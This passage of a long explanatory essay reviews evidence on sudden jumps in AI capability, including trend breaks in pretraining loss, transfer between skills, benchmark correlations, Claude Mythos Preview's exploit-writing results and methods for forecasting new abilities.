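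The gap between the two o3 scores is a clear example of elicitation because both came from the same model. It made 6 attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. The extra attempts roughly halved the share of puzzles it failed, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to interpret because it combines new training with longer reasoning, and OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on most of the test's public training puzzles.

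ARC Prize later estimated that the expensive setting had cost about $4,500 per puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. In December 2025, a year after the announcement, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at less than $12 per puzzle. Judged by affordable results, the breakthrough therefore came about a year later than judged by record scores. In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder second version of the test. The released o3 scored about 3% on it, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

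### Reasoning models as a group

A single model may be a fluke, so Epoch AI looked for the effect across many releases. Its April 2026 study fitted eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
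| Reasoning split | a separate line for each group | A jump and a change of speed |
| Line with an optional bend | one or two segments | At most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily accelerating |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Accelerating |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rapidly accelerating |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

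A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to earlier models and measured how well it predicted those from the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. It also checked whether any single result decided the ranking by dropping observations and seeing if a different curve then predicted best.

On ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, the reasoning split did best overall, with the one-off jump and the two to three times steeper line described earlier. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study gives strong evidence of a speed-up but little evidence of its exact shape. The three measures also overlap, since all lean towards programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

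The split doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because developers began training models to write out their reasoning in the same few months that they increased reinforcement learning and used more computing power on each answer.

A single line fitted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions as tight as WeirdML's, which allows few attempts and no outside tools. That would make sense if much of the speed-up elsewhere came from tools and repeated attempts. However, the index has so little data from before reasoning models that it could easily miss a real change.

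### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2025, accounts of sudden jumps focused mainly on elicitation and reinforcement learning. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published evidence of a change in pretraining. The evidence covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 and measures how well each base model predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, the company values this test because it knows the code is not public.

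GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, equivalent on average to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had about 0.91, equivalent to 2.5 tokens. Progress then almost stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, was little better than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but it was a larger model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and log-perplexity has since fallen below 0.8. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

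In METR's analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second line has a slope of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times the first line's slope of 0.022. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The exact ratio means little. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier record was far from a straight line. It dropped sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then stayed flat for a long time. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 equals nearly seven years of progress at the old rate, mostly because that rate was so low.

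### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed from cl100k to o200k with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart does not correct for the change.

The tokenizer change matters because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a model has a total error of 910 on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total error of 910, but its average rises to 0.96. This effect could have hidden a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

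If the new tokenizer did produce 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this, making the correction would roughly double the earlier rate of improvement and reduce the acceleration to about fourfold. The tokenizer change would then account for part of the flat stretch, but not for the fall in 2026, which came long after the switch.

Ord also objected to using code as the test, because recent models train with more emphasis on code and may have improved less on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the base models of 19 reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that code gives a badly distorted picture. However, the models were not OpenAI's, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes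 weaker.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each point less certain, but random error would be unlikely to push a whole series of models in the same direction. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the break is an artefact. On this evidence, measurement may have exaggerated the contrast between the two periods, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole fall in 2026.

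### A backlog of research or a larger run

OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's graph, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, builds on Brockman's description to explain the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the technical problems, applied the accumulated research and used the computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw regards this as the null hypothesis, which any more dramatic explanation has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

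The explanation fits the long plateau and requires nothing unusual. It fits the period after Spud less well, because combining a backlog in one model should produce one large step, but the loss kept falling. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was still about level with GPT-4.5, so much of the fall came later in the year. gw attributes the continued fall to several successive increases in scale. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave time for them, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months and runs can overlap.

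OpenAI's chart cannot show how much of the gain came from computing power, because it does not give the amount used for each model. Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing power. The notes in *GPT 4.5* allow a rough estimate. OpenAI staff treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in computing power, so half a number would be tenfold. If GPT-4.5 followed that convention, ten times the computing power lowered the loss by 0.034, from 0.91 to 0.876. Reaching 0.76 at the same rate would take another 3.4 tenfold increases, or about 2,500 times as much computing power, which would rule out extra computing power as the only cause.

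But this estimate is sensitive to the tokenizer correction described above, which more than doubles GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 and reduces the required increase from 2,500 times to about 26 times. A moderately larger run with a moderately better recipe could provide that.

If the backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its accumulated research and spare computing power. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though nobody can reliably predict abilities from loss. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and almost three years at the earlier rate.

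### AI-assisted research

AI systems may have sped up the research. They could do so without any single breakthrough, by helping researchers find and test many small gains. Patel and Han relay a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training text through experiments. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

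AI assistance is a weak explanation for the start of the break. If a large run takes three to four months, the developer of a model from February or March 2026 had to settle most of its recipe by about November 2025. Coding agents only became reliable enough for daily work around then, at least for developers such as Willison. OpenAI's staff may have had better agents earlier, but AI assistance is still a more plausible cause of the progress later in 2026 than of the initial break.

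*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's judgement that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI doing research. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause. Agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, so Anthropic's may be the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. This is a serious alternative explanation for the rise in capability scores, but it cannot directly explain a fall in pretraining loss, which is fixed before reinforcement learning begins.

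### Anthropic's curve and Google DeepMind's report

If the cause were specific to OpenAI, other developers' loss curves should show no similar break. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December 2026. In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Each company tests on its own data, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

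This mixed result would make sense if a general improvement in pretraining helped both companies and OpenAI also worked through a backlog that Anthropic didn't have. This is only a reasonable guess, because there is just one curve from each company.

Anthropic's chart also gave outsiders a rare view of progress before release, because it included three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If Anthropic had kept the chart private and released only the November model, the public would not have seen the intermediate steps that its researchers saw.

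Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Widespread use of AI for coding therefore does not guarantee a break in the trend. A few weeks later, however, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

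### A break in loss but not in general ability

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in February 2026, though general capability measures might be expected to bend if base models began to improve several times as fast that month.

In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss, as apparently happened between GPT-4o and o3. The invented figures below show how one source could contribute more and the other less without changing the total.

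| Year | Points from better base models | Points from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

If this explanation is right, the source of OpenAI's progress changed more than its speed did. The researchers present it only as a possibility, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Ivanov's data suggest that both sources are large. He fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. For a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would have continued without any improvement in prediction. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning,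 so the formula does not show which change mattered most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

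## When an improvement in one skill carries over to others

A jump in one skill matters more if other skills improve with it. When training on one kind of task changes a model's performance on another, researchers call it transfer. Transfer can be negative, meaning that the training makes the model worse at the other task.

### How a narrow gain can spread

An improvement in one skill carries over most directly when many tasks share a component, such as using information from the prompt, correcting errors or planning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it knows the subject and avoids careless mistakes. It knows enough to answer 80% of law questions, 60% of chemistry questions and 40% of accounting questions, and it avoids careless mistakes on half of those, so it scores 40%, 30% and 20%. If practice in programming helps it avoid careless mistakes on 90% of them instead,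 its scores rise to 72%, 54% and 36%, although it has learned no more law, chemistry or accounting.

If several skills improved at the same checkpoint, and disabling one component made them all worse again, that would be good evidence that the skills depend on that component. The research on induction heads comes closest to meeting this standard, with evidence from timing and, in small models, from removing the heads.

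A gain can also spread by removing a bottleneck. The model already has the skills it needs, but something keeps it from using them, such as a habit of choosing a poor method. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe this with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy, z, and then carries it out:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,R(z)$$

Here π is the chance of choosing a strategy and R is the chance that it then leads to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can raise the total by changing only π. After training on one problem, the preference spreads to a new problem as follows:

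$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid \text{new}) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid \text{new})\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z \mid \text{trained})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z \mid \text{trained})}\right]^{c}$$

where c measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. Suppose a model can use either equations or trial and error, and training raises the share of attempts that use equations from 20% to 80%. On a new problem that also starts at 20%, with c = 0.5, the share rises to 50%. If equations work 90% of the time on that problem and trial and error works 10% of the time, the success rate goes from 26% to 50%. If trial and error is the better method by the same margin, the success rate falls from 74% to 50%. One change of habit can therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others, even though the model carries out each method as well as before.

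Two signs of a bottleneck are that a little training brings a large gain and that only models that already have the skills benefit. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found both. A Qwen model that already specialised in mathematics improved by 21% on the MATH-500 test after practising on eight graph problems. Llama models improved on the kind of problem they practised, but little of the gain transferred.

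Finally, when a network trains on enough kinds of task, a general method can take up less of its capacity than a separate trick for each kind. Suppose each trick takes up one unit of capacity and the general method takes up 50. The tricks need less capacity for ten kinds of task, but for 1,000 kinds they need 20 times as much as the general method. Researchers can test this explanation by varying how many kinds of task a model practises and then measuring its performance on kinds they left out.

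*Gym-V* (2026) made a similar comparison on tasks that involve images. Training on a broad set of tasks improved performance on new categories, while training on a narrow set reduced it, in the worst cases because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong for other tasks. Transfer was weaker between games with many turns. For example, training on FrozenLake could make a model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

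### General methods and general systems

AlphaZero showed that a general method can produce systems that each play only one game. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts such narrow systems with language models, which were trained only to predict web text but overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the classic example. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained for, such as translation and summarisation. It could do some of them, but mostly badly. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, and was also trained to predict the next token. It was much better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given such examples, it solved every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and 80% of the three-digit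 ones. It also answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, slightly more than the best system trained for that test.

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically for arithmetic or trivia, but text from the web contains plenty of both. Memorised sums explain little of the arithmetic result, since OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Predicting such varied text means practising a huge number of tasks at once, which may have favoured general strategies. GPT-3 could then use the same skill, in-context learning, on any task that a few examples could convey. We cannot tell from GPT-3 alone how much each of these contributed, because OpenAI increased the model's size and the amount of training text at the same time.

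The gains were also uneven. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of five-digit additions and did no better than chance on Word in Context. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it scored 72, while the best specialised system scored 89. OpenAI had trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, and their average scores rose fairly smoothly with size, so the leap looked largest to people who compared only GPT-2 with the biggest GPT-3.

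### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Reinforcement learning on a single subject is a better test of how far a narrow gain spreads than pretraining, because pretraining text covers almost every subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

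Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems by two methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct final answers, while supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
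|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but fine-tuning badly damaged its ability to follow instructions and answer ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less, which may be why the model kept its other skills.

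Much of the transfer to other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench. Reinforcement learning raised the ACPBench score from 10.7 to 65.4 and the average of the other three tests from 36.6 to 46.2. Fine-tuned versions reached about 69 on ACPBench, so the jump did not depend on reinforcement learning. Removing a simple bottleneck, such as difficulty with the answer format, may explain the jump better than a new ability to plan.

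Whether an improvement carries over also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Their starting points may explain some of this difference, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen was a base model.

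The same researchers looked for changes in strategy by comparing 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 afterwards, on each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if training mostly shifts a model towards methods it already has. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier ones. Qwen may already have used those strategies before training, but too rarely for them to appear in the sample. If a model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it 72% of the time.

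*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared transfer between four subjects by training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and testing it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
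| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on any subject helped with mathematics, but little carried over to logic or puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so practice of any kind could help it use what it had learned. On this account, the model still had to learn logic and puzzles.

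The starting scores support this explanation but make the transfer look less impressive. Yang's model started at about 40% on the mathematics test, MATH500. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured 71.6% for the same untrained model on the same test, higher than any trained model in the table. On the science exam, GPQA, Yang's model started at about 10%, although guessing among the four options would earn 25%. Much of the apparent transfer therefore probably came from giving complete answers in the required form.

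Yin and colleagues' own results are better evidence that reasoning can transfer. Practice in mathematics added 8 points on MATH500 and 24 on the programming test HumanEval. The researchers classified the errors on MATH500 and found that most of the gain there came from better reasoning and little from better formatting.

Studies differ on which subject transfers best. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics helped other fields most, whereas in Yang's table it helped science least. The two results are hard to compare because the first paper calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of measuring accuracy directly. Later training can also undo a gain. In Yang's experiments, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 41% on the science exam, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25%.

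The evidence for a shared component is clearer in programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. For most tasks, the reward was the share of requested changes that worked, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which involves adding features to existing software. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take hours and resemble nothing in the training set, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

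Before this training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the target tests. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it was more careful to cover every requirement, test its work and protect existing features. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge. Because so many failed attempts were close to passing, a modest gain in thoroughness could greatly raise an all-or-nothing score.

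The comparison of attempts covered only tasks that the model had newly solved, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. All six benchmarks involve work at a computer terminal or in code, so they show little about transfer to distant fields. But Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which training on office work, with no programming tasks, raised a programming score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

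### Why most benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

Principal component analysis measures how much of this pattern a single dimension can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model and calculates its share of the total variation. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, that share is

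$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, it is 81%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 base models and eight benchmarks. One dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Studies of newer models found similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's larger but less complete collection, the first dimension explains only about half of the variation.

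Some of this agreement comes from newer models being better at most things. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect could be zero or large.

The general factor may also have weakened when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group contains only four models. Scores from four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the measured general factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the skills were unrelated.

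Even a very strong general factor would not prove that training one skill improves another. Suppose developers have to train law and programming separately, and they spend more on both every year, so that their successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on each. The scores correlate perfectly, but extra programming practice would not raise the law score. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives every score, but benchmark scores look nearly the same in both.

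Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in a second dimension, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. Experiments that train one skill and then test others provide much better evidence. Studies of reinforcement learning show strong transfer between some skills and almost none between others, so real skills lie between the two extremes.

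### Claude Mythos and cybersecurity

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was much better at cybersecurity than its predecessors. It could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Largely for this reason, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for defensive work.

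Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) summarises Anthropic's first comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new academic benchmarks.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox, over several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
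| ExploitGym: successful exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: attacks that ran any code they chose, for 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 0 | 21 |

An exploit usually needs a chain of steps, so this scoring can exaggerate a change in skill. If every ExploitGym task had ten independent steps, an improvement from 66% to 84% per step would produce the whole tenfold rise. ExploitBench also records partial progress, which shows where the models stopped. All of them could trigger the flaws, and the newer ones made some progress inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains an attack. Only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the sandbox, doing so for more than half of the flaws. This suggests that one difficult stage had held earlier models back.

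According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse, Anthropic attributed the new skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit security training. The model may still have seen security material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes training data from the web, private datasets and text generated by other models, and learning to find and repair bugs teaches much of what an attacker needs. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish a comparison with a version trained without, for example, the extra coding practice, so the results do not show which improvement mattered most.

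Anthropic had some warning of a strong model, but the *System Card* mentions no forecast of this particular leap. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, and the company was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal safety review before staff could use the model widely. An early version became available inside the company on 24 February, and the *System Card* describes the leap in cybersecurity as something found in testing. Anthropic also judged that the model's general gains were above the previous trend, so the jump was not confined to security.

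Outside tests found a less abrupt change. The UK's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. This fits the view that general progress was responsible, although both companies could also have increased their work on security.

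### Tasks without a clear right answer

A computer can check the results of exploits, mathematics and most programming tasks. Gains on these tasks carry over less readily to tasks that depend on judgement. Yin and colleagues tested this by training small models with either an automatic answer checker or a reward model, a network that scores whole responses according to human preferences. The results below are for Qwen3-4B. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred its answers in open-ended conversation to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

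| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation less than half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable questions did not close the gap, as a model that another group had trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3% in conversation. An answer checker does not reward clarity or tone, whereas a reward model can reward both and may also favour correct reasoning.

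The AI judge and the reward model may favor some of the same kinds of answers, which would inflate the conversation score. But on a second conversation test, Yin and colleagues still found a gap, 77.0% to 62.8%, after adjusting for length and formatting. They used only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gap could differ in the largest models.

Experience with larger models suggests that hard-to-check skills can also improve quickly, but sometimes later. In August 2026, Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to build a game about a raccoon heist. The game had 3D graphics and looked like a game but played very poorly, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's version became dull after 90 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, was the first model he had used that seemed to understand fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing a strategy game after being told the game was not fun enough, and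 he found the result deeply entertaining.

Willison also noticed a rapid improvement in 3D modelling over the same months. He could not tell whether developers had aimed for it or whether it was a side effect of work on spatial awareness for robots. Outsiders often face this problem because they seldom know which tasks a model was trained on.

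## Forecasting a jump before it happens

A useful forecast specifies which ability will appear and roughly when, early enough for someone to act on it. Forecasts must also avoid false alarms, because developers would soon ignore warnings that came in every run. Researchers have tried extrapolating from smaller models, making tests easier so that weak models show the first signs of a skill, watching for precursors during a run, and asking people for their predictions.

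### Extrapolating from smaller models

The forecaster trains a series of small models with the same recipe, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the computing power of the planned model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. To predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, OpenAI fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is computing power, c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and a and b are fitted constants. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and it closely matched the final loss.

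OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. For a group of problems, it used

$$-\,\text{mean}\,\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a model with ten times the computing power solves it in 5%. The negative logarithm falls from 4.61 to 3.00, or by a factor of 0.65. Two more tenfold increases bring it down to 1.27, which corresponds to a pass rate of 28%.

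The method fails if the small models never solve a problem, because their success rate is then zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The results are strong evidence that a known skill can improve predictably, but a new skill would have been easiest to see on the 15 omitted problems.

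A trend can also change direction. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why loss is easier to predict than answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears. They took five families of models and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

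1. The model gives the correct option a probability out of all possible text.
2. The test compares this with the probabilities of the other options on offer.
3. The model earns a point if the correct option comes out on top.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability from the first step closely tracked computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the comparison in the second step, this was true of only about 40%. Accuracy tracked computing power even less closely.

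Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because the forecaster has to predict the probability a model will give each wrong option as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 50%. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

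These errors don't cancel out over many questions. Shifting probability from one wrong option to another makes no difference unless one of them has enough probability to beat the right answer.

Using the Brier score did not restore predictability. This continuous score had made some apparent jumps disappear in the earlier dispute over emergence, so a score can remove a jump and still be hard to forecast. The explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, because a model that writes a program or a proof has no short list of wrong options.

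### How often the curves fail

Many forecasters work in two stages. They predict a model's loss, then use the loss to predict its score on a task. In the simplest case, the score y depends on the loss x through

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a predictable scaling curve. On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this diversity a major obstacle to extrapolation.

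The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks from two studies and showed three on which the trends looked different. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. Changing the text used to measure loss could even change which of two training datasets seemed better.

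The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and one kind of curve, so it is not a general success rate. Some failures also have simple causes. On the reading test BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They skipped the loss stage, which they argue compounds errors, and predicted accuracy directly from computing power:

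$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The researchers fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

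The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed in this test. They also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores are noisy. Leaving out those runs makes sense for predicting how a visible skill will grow, but it removes the plateau before a jump, so the method can't predict when a skill will first appear. The test also doesn't show whether the method would stay accurate over the thousandfold range that OpenAI attempted.

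### Fine-tuning models that still fail

If a small model scores zero on a task, a forecaster can make the task easier until the model begins to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by giving the model extra training on the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in pretraining, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. The improvement began earlier when the models were fine-tuned on more examples.

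They described performance as flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\,0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are fitted constants. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, the forecaster sets D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. In the invented case below, the largest available model has a loss of 1.95.

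| Examples of the task | Loss at which the skill appears |
|---|---|
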